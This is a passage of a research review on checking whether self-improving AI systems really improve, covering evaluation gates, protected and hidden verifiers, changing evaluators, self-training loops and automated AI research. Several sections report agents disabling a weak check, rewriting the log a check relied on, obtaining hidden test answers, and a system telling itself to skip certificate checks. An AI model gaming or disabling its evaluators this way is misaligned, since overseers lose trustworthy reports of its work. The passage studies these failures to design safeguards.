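A perfect gate becomes possible if the score counts only answers given within T steps and the proposer offers a limited number of candidates. The gate runs the incumbent and every candidate for up to T steps and compares the results. It now correctly rejects the candidate q. To do its job, q would have to run the gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it times out and scores 0.

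This gate is perfect only as measured by the timed score. For interactive tasks, the proof also requires a limited set of actions and responses, a known probability for each response, and a limit on the agent's computation at each step. Real customers and websites don't meet these conditions.

Moser and colleagues show that the timed score can rise in every round while the true score falls. Suppose the first version of a program solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the time limit. Each update makes the program solve one more task within the limit and give up on another.

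| Version | Solved quickly | Solved slowly | Not solved | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate with no measurement error accepts all five updates, and the program ends up solving half as many tasks. A regression guard with the same time limit would not detect the loss, because each version solves every task that the previous version solved in time, plus one more. More tasks, a held-out set or a statistical test would not reveal it either with the same limit. Whether it is a loss depends on the purpose, since a user who needs quick answers would prefer version 5. Time limits like this are normal. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, for example, the agent had an hour for each Terminal-Bench task, and a timeout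 counted as a failure.

### What proof-based gates miss

If a perfect gate is impossible, a developer can choose which kind of error to avoid. A gate can avoid all false accepts by rejecting everything, or all false rejects by accepting everything. A proof-based gate like the Gödel machine's is a more useful compromise, because it makes no false accepts as long as its axioms are true.

Moser and colleagues prove that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements, whatever proof system it uses and however much time it has. A program could in principle list every change the gate would ever accept by trying all possible proofs, but no program can list every real improvement. This is because confirming that a candidate is better may require establishing that the incumbent runs forever without giving an answer, and running the incumbent for any length of time cannot establish that. The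 theorem does not show whether a developer would care about the missed improvements.

### How far the theorems apply to real systems

These worst-case results show that every gate fails on some candidate, but not how often. A gate that made one mistake in a million decisions would be excellent. Moser and colleagues state that the theorems do not rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted purposes.

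They describe q as the formal counterpart of an agent that hacks its evaluator, but the observed cases were much simpler. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent disabled a weak check and did not need to predict a verdict. Existing loops also use time limits and a finite number of candidates, and q stops working under those conditions. The drift example is more relevant to these loops because it requires no hostile proposer or self-reference. It is artificial, though, so it proves that this kind of decline is possible but not that it is common.

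### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

The most basic safeguard is to stop the proposer from changing the evaluator. Lin and colleagues let the agent that edits the harness write only to the harness's folder. It can read the verifier, the results of earlier runs, the model settings and the program that records what the agent does, but it can't change them. This stops the agent from turning off the verifier, or from raising the score by switching to a stronger model or allowing more reasoning instead of improving the harness.

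Protecting the recording program matters as much as protecting the verifier. In the tool-use experiment, the agent wrote the log that the check relied on, so it could defeat the check without having access to the check itself. Developers therefore need to protect everything a verdict depends on, including code that appears to belong to the agent. Lu argues formally that moving a check from the verifier to the harness changes nothing if the system still accepts the same solutions. By the same reasoning, whether an edit needs special permission should depend on how it affects verdicts, not on which file it changes.

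Read-only access to the evaluator does not stop an agent from finding hidden answers or exploiting a test that is too lenient. In some of the cheating METR found, agents obtained information about hidden tests and expected answers, which did not require changing the evaluator. Preventing this requires hiding that information from the agent.

### Hiding the check

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write their own tests and measures what a hidden check adds. Seven language models wrote programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a model could edit both its program and the tests that judged it. The researchers measured the programs separately under conditions hidden from the models, such as a game that sometimes repeats the player's previous action.

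In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on its own tests, but 15 programs did worse than random play in the separate measurement. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because a model that misunderstands a game may build the same mistake into the program and its tests.

Restricting how the models edited their tests did not reliably help. In Breakout, the game Guo and colleagues studied most closely, a rule that tests could only become stricter lowered the final score for four of six models. Requiring each program to beat a trivial one had the same effect. Tests can become stricter about cases that don't matter, and a program can lose earlier abilities and still beat a trivial program.

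A short inequality shows the limit of any rule that relies on evidence the agent controls. Let α be the rule's false-reject rate and β its false-accept rate. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the evidence looks for good and bad candidates. It is 0 if the evidence looks the same for both and 1 if the evidence always tells them apart. Suppose an agent's tests pass all good candidates and 95% of bad ones, and provide no other information. TV is then 0.05, so the two error rates add up to at least 95% under any rule. The quantity J from the section on wrong verdicts, which determines whether training on a verifier's rewards works, can't exceed 0.05 either.

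Their remedy, SEAL, lets the agent keep its tests for debugging, but a fixed program makes the final decision by running the candidate and the incumbent on hidden games. If the candidate is clearly worse, SEAL restores the incumbent and its tests. The researchers fixed the games in advance, so the agent cannot choose easy ones. It learns only whether the candidate passed, so it has no score to optimise. Guo and colleagues call the hidden games an audit, but they serve as a selection set because SEAL uses the results to decide which program to keep.

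The table shows final Breakout scores, averaged over three runs. A random player scores 1.7 and a person about 30.

| Model | No protection | SEAL | SEAL with hidden scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

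SEAL did better than no protection with every model, and revealing the scores reduced its benefit with five of the six. The differences for individual models are uncertain, since Doubao's three runs with SEAL spanned 52 points.

These runs did not all involve the same number of proposals. A smaller comparison, covering four models, used the same number in every run. The average final score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with SEAL. A gate that used the agent's own tests and restored the earlier version after a failure reached 13.9. So about four-fifths of the gain came from a gate that could keep a good version, and the rest came from the hidden check.

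A hidden check still measures only a sample of what matters. In one longer run, SEAL accepted a change that raised the hidden score from 12.7 to 14.2, but the separately measured score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates and kept this version.

### Separate permissions

A proposer that cannot edit the evaluator can still do harm if it can install its own changes. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) proposes that a change should take effect without human approval only if the system can undo it and someone has measured the verifier and found it strong enough. A prompt edit could meet both conditions, but an irreversible change needs human approval even if the verifier is strong.

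The paper measures a verifier's strength by calculating the Matthews correlation, a measure similar to kappa, between its verdicts and those of a trusted verifier. For the verifier in the earlier worked table, the correlation is 0.60 and kappa is 0.59. The system also has to test whether an undo worked. Because an agent's behaviour varies even when nothing has changed, the paper includes a trial with no change to measure this variation. The system also has to track actions that a rollback can't reverse, such as issuing a refund.

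Another question in the paper is whether undoing a change requires new approval from the verifier. If the old version is still in storage, the system can usually restore it without new approval. This is especially important when the change is to the verifier itself, because a faulty new verifier could block the repair if it had to approve its own removal.

A change in permissions can also look like a gain in ability. Lu showed the difference with a program that repairs small logical formulas. Giving it the verifier's counterexamples improved its search, cutting the average number of verifier calls from 1,094 to about 10, but did not change which repairs it could make. Letting it edit every part of a formula, instead of only the lowest level, raised the number of functions it could produce from 81 to 2,187 simply by removing a restriction. A loop that could widen its own permissions might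 report both changes as self-improvement, so developers should record permission changes separately.

### Re-evaluation with a larger budget

Moser and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed budget for ordinary rounds and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger one. In the ten-task example, a time limit long enough for the slow answers would show that version 5 solves half as many tasks as version 0. The comparison should include an old version as well as the latest incumbent, so that small losses don't build up unnoticed.

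This need not require a very large budget. If a loop evaluates each version once, and every tenth version again with ten times the budget, it at most doubles its total evaluation budget. The larger budget also has a limit, though, and losses beyond it stay hidden. A proposer that can predict the schedule might also behave differently in those rounds. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast a system could decline under these conditions. An unpredictable schedule would presumably make it harder for the proposer to adapt.

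### Evaluators that are meant to change

An evaluator that never changes has problems too. Its tests may contain errors, as SWE-bench's did, and a learned judge may be too weak to assess a system that has improved. *J-Zero* (2026) compares training a judge alongside the model with keeping the judge frozen. The version with the frozen judge kept pace at first but fell behind once the model's answers became too good for the judge to tell better ones from worse ones.

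If the system and its evaluator both change, a higher score may come from either. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, warn that revising an evaluator with outputs it previously selected can reinforce its blind spots. They suggest scoring saved versions of the system with different versions of the evaluator. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, add a protected reference, an evaluator that the self-improvement loop cannot change.

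Suppose a loop reports that its score rose from 60% to 74% during a period in which its evaluator also changed. Scoring the old and new agents with all three evaluators might give these invented results:

| Agent | Old evaluator | New evaluator | Protected reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| New | 61% | 74% | 58% |

The unchanged old agent scores 12 points higher under the new evaluator. Only 2 of the 14 points come from the difference between the agents, and the reference shows no gain. Scoring saved outputs instead of rerunning the agents keeps their random variation out of the comparison between evaluators.

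The old evaluator may have rejected correct answers, so the 12 points do not prove that the new one is too lenient. To find out, a developer can compare the two evaluators' verdicts with the reference on the outputs where they disagree, or have a person check those outputs. Here the reference is closer to the old evaluator's totals, but totals can match when the verdicts on individual outputs differ.

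*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around controlled changes of this kind. The system divides the search into periods and freezes the evaluator within each one, so all agents face the same standard. Meanwhile, it develops rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. At the end of a period, the best rival replaces the evaluator only if it scores higher than the current one on this set. If the measured accuracy of each evaluator is off by at most η, the new one can be at most 2η less accurate than the old one on the fixed set.

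After an evaluator is replaced, the system deletes every score that depended on it, because the old and new scores would not be comparable. It stores the agents' outputs and rescores them only when the search needs them again. The periods between replacements also grow longer as the search continues. If each replacement comes after twice as many evaluations as the one before, the total rescoring is at most twice the number of evaluations in the search. The code that runs the scoring stays fixed throughout.

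On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the best agent from the Red Queen search solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. Both searches used the benchmark's tests, but the Red Queen search also had a model that reviewed patches and improved over time. The comparison therefore does not separate the benefit of adding a reviewer from the benefit of letting it change. On Polyglot, the Red Queen search led by only 1.8 points, though it used fewer tokens. In scientific writing, the share of papers that a panel of AI models accepted rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, which is weaker evidence of better papers than human judgements would be.

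*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) points out that comparing a changing evaluator with a frozen one tests whether changing the evaluator helps, but not whether the system has become better at improving itself. Testing the latter requires comparing the old and new versions of the part that proposes improvements.

The fixed examples are an important safeguard, but the system uses them to choose evaluators, so the evaluators' scores on them will tend to overstate their accuracy on new examples, as with any reused selection set. Labels on human papers may also be a poor guide to the faults of AI-written papers. For paper reviewing, Iacob and colleagues therefore added AI-written papers that earlier evaluators had accepted, and rewarded new evaluators for rejecting them. This reduced the reviewers' tendency to favour AI-written papers. But some of the added papers may have deserved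 acceptance, so the reward could also teach an evaluator to reject good work.

Replacing a faulty evaluator doesn't remove the changes it has already let through. In an experiment by Roesner and Kohno that Pu and colleagues describe, Hyperagents worked on tasks involving untrusted security certificates. The system gave itself a standing instruction to skip certificate checks, and its successors wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The Red Queen search deletes outdated scores but keeps the agents that those scores helped to produce. After correcting an evaluator, a developer needs to retest the changes it approved, including any that later versions have inherited. Pu and colleagues recommend recording which components depend on which, so that a change to one can trigger new checks on the others.

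## Training on self-generated data with and without outside evidence

Systems that train on their own output mostly follow the same loop as STaR, in which the model writes answers, a verifier judges them, and the model trains on those that pass. STaR's verifier compares each answer with a known correct one, which brings outside evidence into every round. Most questions have no known answer, and the easiest substitute is to have the model judge its own work. Any gain must then come from the model recognising good answers more reliably than it produces them.

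### Measuring the generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a quantity that researchers can measure. Let J(m) be the average score of model m's answers. A verifier v gives each answer a weight, for example 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if not, and m[v] stands for the answers after this reweighting. The generation–verification gap is

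gap(m, v) = J(m[v]) − J(m).

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. When it verifies its own answers, it accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 48 correct and 16 wrong ones. Accepted answers are right 75% of the time, compared with 60% for all answers, so the gap is 15 points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. Here that is 15/40, or 37.5%.

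They measured the gap before any training, because training can raise a score for unrelated reasons. When they trained two of the smaller models, accuracy rose in the first round by more than the gap, because the models also learned to write their answers in the required format.

The main experiments used base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers per question. The models judged answers by estimating the probability that each was correct, reasoning before giving a score, or comparing pairs in a knockout tournament. On two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models gained little or nothing with most methods. When the models reasoned before scoring, the relative gap rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing used for pretraining. The absolute gap showed no such trend, since a better model has fewer errors left to filter out. With the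 other model held fixed, the gap widened with a larger verifier and narrowed with a larger generator.

Other tasks gave very different results. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, for three Qwen-2 models on trivia questions and 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles.

| Model | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
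| 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The trivia result is unsurprising, because a model that doesn't know a fact has little to check an answer against. The Sudoku result is more surprising, because checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. The smaller models apparently could not do even this easier task reliably, while the largest nearly tripled its accuracy by filtering its own answers.

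### The gap for factual knowledge

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how this gap develops while a model learns a fact. They invented 150 facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences about each. They tested separately whether the models could supply the missing answer and whether they could accept the correct answer and reject a wrong one. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old answers collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. Current models from OpenAI and Google showed a similar pattern with real share prices and basketball scores.

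The two studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the trivia result. Davidson and colleagues mainly gave the models candidate answers to judge, whereas Song and colleagues filtered answers that the models had written. If the right answer never appears among a model's samples, even a perfect verifier can't select it, and the gap is zero. A model also rates its own mistakes as plausible, so they are probably harder for it to reject than mistakes from elsewhere.

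Davidson and colleagues also replaced some facts with new versions. The models then gave only the new answer when asked a question, but accepted both the old and the new one when asked to verify it. Such a model would be a poor filter for training data from other sources, because it would let outdated statements through.

### When a majority vote teaches the wrong answer

For questions with a short final answer, a model can grade its own answers by voting. It answers the same question many times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise.

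Voting helps if the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. Even if all its wrong answers are the same, the right answer gets more than half of 32 votes about 84% of the time, and more votes make this more likely. Training on the winning answer raises the model's accuracy on that question.

Suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time, the same wrong answer 50% of the time, and various other wrong answers the remaining 20%. With 32 votes, the common wrong answer beats the right one about 88% of the time, and with more votes it wins almost always. When it wins, the vote rewards none of the correct answers and five-sevenths of the wrong ones. J, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones, determines the direction of training. Here it is −0.71, so training drives out the right answer.

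A real set of questions contains both kinds. If 70 out of 100 are of the first kind and 30 of the second, the model starts with an average accuracy of 51%. Training it to always give its usual majority answer to each question raises this to 70%. But the original model could answer practically every question correctly at least once in 32 attempts, while the trained model can do so for only 70. A further round of training changes nothing, because the model's answers to each question now all agree.

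Song and colleagues found much the same pattern when they repeated their loop on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models, although these models judged answers individually instead of voting. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For the 7B model, the chance that at least one of k answers was correct rose over the rounds when k was small and fell when k was large. The researchers suggest that the model could not recognise correct answers it rarely gave, so training removed them.

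### Self-agreement as a reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested how long reinforcement learning can keep improving a model when majority voting determines the rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers per question and received a reward for each one that matched the majority. The latest version of the model supplied the votes, so the labels changed as training went on. The researchers trained the model separately on three sets of maths problems and measured its accuracy on competition problems outside those sets.

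At its best, the model roughly doubled its starting accuracy on all three training sets. On two of them, it matched a model trained with the correct answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three-quarters of the final performance of training with correct answers. Accuracy then collapsed while the self-assigned reward jumped, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This maximizes the reward under a majority vote, since 32 identical answers all earn full reward whatever the question. Accuracy also collapsed on the easier MATH problems when training went on for more than two passes.

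The early gains are harder to interpret than the collapse because Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as noted earlier, improved even with random rewards. Some of the gains may therefore have had little to do with the accuracy of the votes, and the paper has no results for another model family.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Stopping early, using 1% of the DAPO problems with their correct answers to find the peak.
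- Taking all the votes once from the original model and keeping those labels fixed. This stabilised training and gave similar accuracy.
- Training only on the easiest third of the problems. Accuracy held up over three passes and reached a level comparable to training on the whole set with correct answers.

The last remedy worked even when the easy problems were chosen by how strongly the model's answers agreed, which requires no labels. Keeping the labels fixed prevents the collapse because one repeated answer no longer earns a reward on every question. But it can't correct the original model's consistent mistakes, because those become permanent labels.

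### Critique without new evidence

A model can also try to improve an answer without training, by criticising and rewriting it. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025), a study of stalled self-critique, ran 144 sequences of critique and rewriting with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks. Half the sequences included one outside check, such as a calculation or the verification of a fact.

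Edit distance measures how much a text changes between versions, and is 0 when they are identical. Without a check, it fell by between 37% (Gemini) and 84% (Claude). Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly, so the smaller edits were not a sign that the answers had become correct. In sequences with a check, edit distance rose from 0.148 before the check to 0.190 after it.

DeVilling interprets this rise as a recovery of real reasoning. But a model usually edits its answer after receiving new information, whether or not the edit improves it, and the paper gives no accuracy figures for the sequences with a check. The models were also small, and newer systems have long surpassed them.

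Chen and colleagues describe better evidence that self-critique fails to correct errors. In the work they describe, Huang and colleagues found that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying to can make answers worse. Since then, most new systems have based their critiques on something external, such as the result of running code or a retrieved document. Self-critique still has some value when a task has explicit requirements that the model can recheck, such as a word limit.

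### Model collapse

A model trained on its own unfiltered output can get worse from one generation to the next, which researchers call model collapse. One cause is that rare material disappears. If 1% of texts concern a rare disease, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A model trained only on that sample would never learn about the disease, so the texts it generates for the next model would leave it out too.

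Another cause is that each generation adds its own sampling error. Suppose the "model" is an estimate of an average, based on 1,000 real measurements. The next version estimates the average from 1,000 measurements that the first one generated, and so on. After ten such rounds, the variance of the estimate is eleven times its original value. If each synthetic set is twice as large as the set before it, the variance never reaches double its original value. If each round combines 1,000 new synthetic measurements with the original 1,000 real ones, the variance levels off at one and a third times its original value. Both methods prevent the collapse, but neither produces a better estimate than the first one, because the synthetic measurements contain no new information about the real average.

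Research on actual models broadly agrees, according to the review in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that repeated training on unfiltered output distorts what a model produces and narrows its range. Other studies found that accumulating data across training rounds keeps the error within limits, and that mixing in real data stabilises training. Quality still declines over time without enough fresh real data. Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a small share of synthetic data can do harm.

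### Filtering synthetic data with a verifier

Filtering can do more than prevent decline, because a verifier may bring in information that the model lacks. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a small model that predicts the eigenvalues of matrices. The model could often produce a good answer without being able to identify it. Its usual answer was within 1% of the truth on 20.2% of problems. When it kept 50 candidate answers for each problem, at least one was that accurate on 60.4% of problems, but the candidate it rated most likely was that accurate on only 19.2%.

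They then proved how good a verifier must be in a simplified case. A model learns to sort examples into two classes from unlimited synthetic data, and the verifier's errors affect both classes equally. In the notation used earlier, t is the share of correct examples that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong ones. Training leads to the best possible classifier as long as the generator's error rate is below

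p* = t / (t + f).

The threshold p* is the generator error rate at which half of the accepted examples are wrong. Above it, the trained model gets every answer wrong. A verifier that accepts 80% of correct examples (t) and 40% of wrong ones (f) can therefore handle a generator that is wrong up to two-thirds of the time. This requirement is stricter than the one for reinforcement learning with random errors, where t only has to exceed f, because reinforcement learning compares answers with each other instead of imitating every answer that passes.

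Feng and colleagues tested the idea by training new eigenvalue models on up to 10 million synthetic examples. Without a filter, the new model did worse than the one that generated the data, even with 50 times as many examples as the generator had trained on. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tried filters that accepted every correct example and a random share of the wrong ones. The new model overtook the generator at a p* of about 0.65, meaning the filter let through about 54% of wrong examples. For a generator that is wrong 80% of the time, the formula would allow only 25%, so training tolerated more wrong examples than the theory predicted. One likely reason is that errors in eigenvalues go in different directions and partly cancel out, which two-class errors can't do. The errors would not cancel this way if a verifier always passed the same kind of wrong answer.

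A second experiment, on news summaries, shows that a more capable model isn't always a better filter. Llama-2 wrote the summaries, and the experiment compared three ways of selecting which ones to train on. Selecting those closest to human-written summaries worked best. Selecting those to which Llama-2 assigned the highest probability also produced a better model than the original. Using Llama-3's probabilities instead worked about as well as random selection, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2. Feng and colleagues point out that Llama-2's success was not pure self-improvement, because the system could select from many real articles outside its original training set.

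### The verifier's own bias sets the limit

Yi and colleagues studied what happens when filtering continues for many rounds. In their model, a system estimates some unknown quantities, and the verifier accepts data close enough to the values it assumes for them. They prove that each round pulls the estimates towards these assumed values, and that with enough data the estimates reach them. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change the final estimates.

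Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier believes it is 10.5, and the system starts with an estimate of 9. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's belief and sampling noise is negligible, the estimates go as follows:

| Round | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 9.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 10.13 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 10.31 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 10.41 | 0.41 |
| Many | 10.50 | 0.50 |

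The system improves for two rounds and then gets worse, although the verifier never changes. It still ends closer to the truth than it started. A system that began at 10.2 would only get worse. More synthetic data or a stricter threshold cannot reduce the final error, because that error depends on the verifier's bias.

In their experiment with images of handwritten digits, the generator improved by learning indirectly from real images through its verifier. It started with 500 real images and trained for 40 rounds on the most realistic 10% of its own output. Its score on a measure of image quality, where lower is better, fell to 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. The verifier in this run had trained on those same 60,000 images. With verifiers that had seen fewer real images, the generator plateaued early or got worse. In a test on news summaries, the filter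 used more direct outside evidence by comparing the model's output with summaries written by people.

### Self-play with a program or proof checker

Self-play seems to need the least outside help, because the model also invents the questions. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model proposes programming puzzles and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks the results. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. The model must work out one of the three from the others, such as an input that produces a given output. When the program is missing, the model sees several input-output pairs, and the program it writes must also work on pairs it hasn't seen.

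The interpreter runs every proposed program first and discards those that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs in two runs. The correct answer to a valid puzzle is therefore whatever the program does. The model cannot earn a reward by agreeing with itself, as it could under a majority vote.

The choice of puzzles has no such grounding. The proposer earns 1 − r for a puzzle, where r is the share of the model's attempts that succeed, and nothing if all or none succeed. This formula gives the highest reward to the hardest puzzles that the model can still sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, a puzzle solved once earns 0.875 and one solved four times earns 0.5. The reward is the same whether a puzzle is hard because it requires a useful method or because it involves a lot of tedious arithmetic. The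 interpreter also doesn't check the model's reasoning, and the researchers noticed that Llama-3.1-8B occasionally wrote worrying thoughts during training.

Results on human-written benchmarks suggest that the puzzles were useful. Training on them raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on code and maths from 40.2 to 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on curated problems. Its maths score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although this training included no maths problems, but several models trained on curated maths problems scored higher. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 points from training on curated problems. "Zero data" refers only to this stage of training, since all the models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code.

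A proof checker would ground self-play in a similar way, by confirming that proofs are valid but not that the theorems are worth proving. A proposer could therefore fill the training set with variations on trivial theorems, so the system would also need some measure of difficulty or usefulness. A proof checker gives less information about a failed attempt than running code does. Running a program that finishes always reveals the right output, but if a model can't prove a statement, the statement may be false or just difficult.

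### How much outside evidence is enough

The case that models can improve without outside labels is fairly strong. A single answer often doesn't reflect everything a model has learned, and voting or checking can help it use that knowledge more consistently. Song and colleagues found positive gaps in maths across several model families, and Shafayat and colleagues matched training with correct answers on two sets of problems. Although these systems needed no outside answers, they still used outside information, since people wrote the problems and the summarisation model learned from new articles. Their gains also came from abilities the models already had, and the gap closed once training had made full use of them.

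Stopping a training loop before it collapses takes little outside evidence. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems. By the earlier estimate, a set of that size can detect a change of about 10 points, so it can catch a collapse but not a slow decline of 2 or 3 points. A sudden jump in how often the model's answers agree with each other is also a useful warning, and measuring it requires no labels.

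Keeping a self-training loop from going wrong takes much more outside evidence. In the arithmetic experiments described earlier, where an ordinary verifier had an exploitable flaw, preventing collapse required a perfect verifier on every second training step. More filtered data can make up for a verifier's random errors, as in the eigenvalue experiment, but not for systematic ones, which require evidence from a source without the same bias.

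Outside evidence also has to cover the questions that the model consistently gets wrong. In the voting example, checking 100 random questions would show that roughly 30% of the majority answers were wrong, but not which of the unchecked answers were wrong. The level of agreement would hardly help identify them, because the most common answer gets 60% of the votes on questions where the majority is right and 50% where it is wrong. A developer with a limited number of checks would probably do better to use them where another model or a tool disagrees with the majority answer, although this would still miss mistakes that the two have in common.

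## Checking gains when the system does AI research

When an AI system works on training code, algorithms or research agents, no single test can show whether a change is an advance. The quickest evidence comes from a short experiment that measures, for example, a small model's loss (its prediction error) or a program's running time. Developers can then try the change on a larger model, repeat the experiment, or ask experts whether the result is sound. These checks take far more time or resources, so a loop that tries hundreds of changes can usually run them only on the changes that did well in the short experiment.

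### What a quick metric saves

Karpathy (2025), in *nanochat*, a small open-source program for training language models, recommends testing ideas on a 12-layer model, which trains in about five minutes on a machine that rents for about $24 an hour. The goal is to reduce the time needed to train a larger model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. In March 2026, this took about two hours. Testing 700 changes would take 58 hours and cost about $1,400 on the small model, compared with 58 days and about $33,600 on the larger one.

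However, results from the small model don't always hold for larger ones. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, where Karpathy explains each record, gives an example. He had tuned the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each weight update, to about half a million tokens on the 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with a million. Correcting this helped cut the training time from 2.91 to 2.76 hours. Karpathy therefore accepts only changes that work at every depth.

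### Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy later automated this kind of search with a program called autoresearch. An agent edits the training code, trains a small model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the loss on validation text falls. According to its documentation, autoresearch runs about 12 experiments an hour. The fixed time limit makes edits comparable, whether they change the model's size or its design. But it also favours edits that suit the machine being used, so results can't be compared across different computers.

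In March 2026, Karpathy left an agent running for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, as Fortune (2026) reported. He then applied the changes to a 24-layer model, and the time to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

Repeated runs reported on the leaderboard suggest that the new record is much less likely to be luck than the one it replaced. A model matches GPT-2 if it scores above 0.2565 on CORE, a combination of 22 evaluations. Karpathy trained the previous record-holder seven times. Its average was 0.2571, about 0.3 standard errors above the threshold, and three of the runs fell below the threshold. The version with the agent's changes averaged 0.2690 over five runs. If its scores vary as much as the earlier ones, that average is about five standard errors above the threshold.

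CORE also helps check whether the agent's edits overfit the validation text, a risk because the agent had used its validation score hundreds of times. CORE consists of different tasks, so a gain that came only from fitting that text would probably not have appeared there.

The test on the larger model covered all the changes together, so it can't show that each one helps. An earlier autoresearch run kept 15 changes from 83 experiments, according to Garry's List, a blog. One of them, a short warm-up period at the start of training, didn't help when it was retested in a later session. Even the 24-layer model is tiny by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence about training leading models.

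### Records in a public contest

A second round of autoresearch lowered the time to 1.65 hours, but Karpathy had told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, the code from the NanoGPT speedrun. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible. In an April note, METR (2026) examined all 77 records in the contest's main track, which had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

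Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. The ideas behind these four were mostly modest, such as a more efficient way for a small program to use memory. One agent, Station, also noticed something people had missed for months, that the compiled code was ignoring a setting. METR did not conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because four records are too few and many recent human records were also modest. The contest also doesn't record failed attempts, computing costs or how much the human partners guided the agents.

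Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents on a later version of the contest and released the logs of about 10,000 runs. The company found that the agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods but needed new human records to keep improving. Karpathy's second round fits this pattern.

Anyone can check a record in a contest like this by rerunning it. Sometimes other developers also adopt a method from the contest, which is stronger evidence of its value than any leaderboard time. Muon, a training method invented for the speedrun, was later used in training two very large models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

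### AlphaEvolve's evaluators and deployments

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve scores programs with an evaluator that users write. To save money, it can test candidates in stages, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Google's 2025 white paper describes a rule AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to machines in the company's data centres. The rule did well in a simulator, and after deployment it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, in line with the simulation. AlphaEvolve also found faster code for an operation used in training Gemini, which shortened the training by 1%.

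These deployments test more than an evaluator can, because the programs have to work on real jobs. But the figures are Google's own, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements. They can, however, check AlphaEvolve's mathematical constructions, because those are public.

### Evaluation noise in AIRA₂

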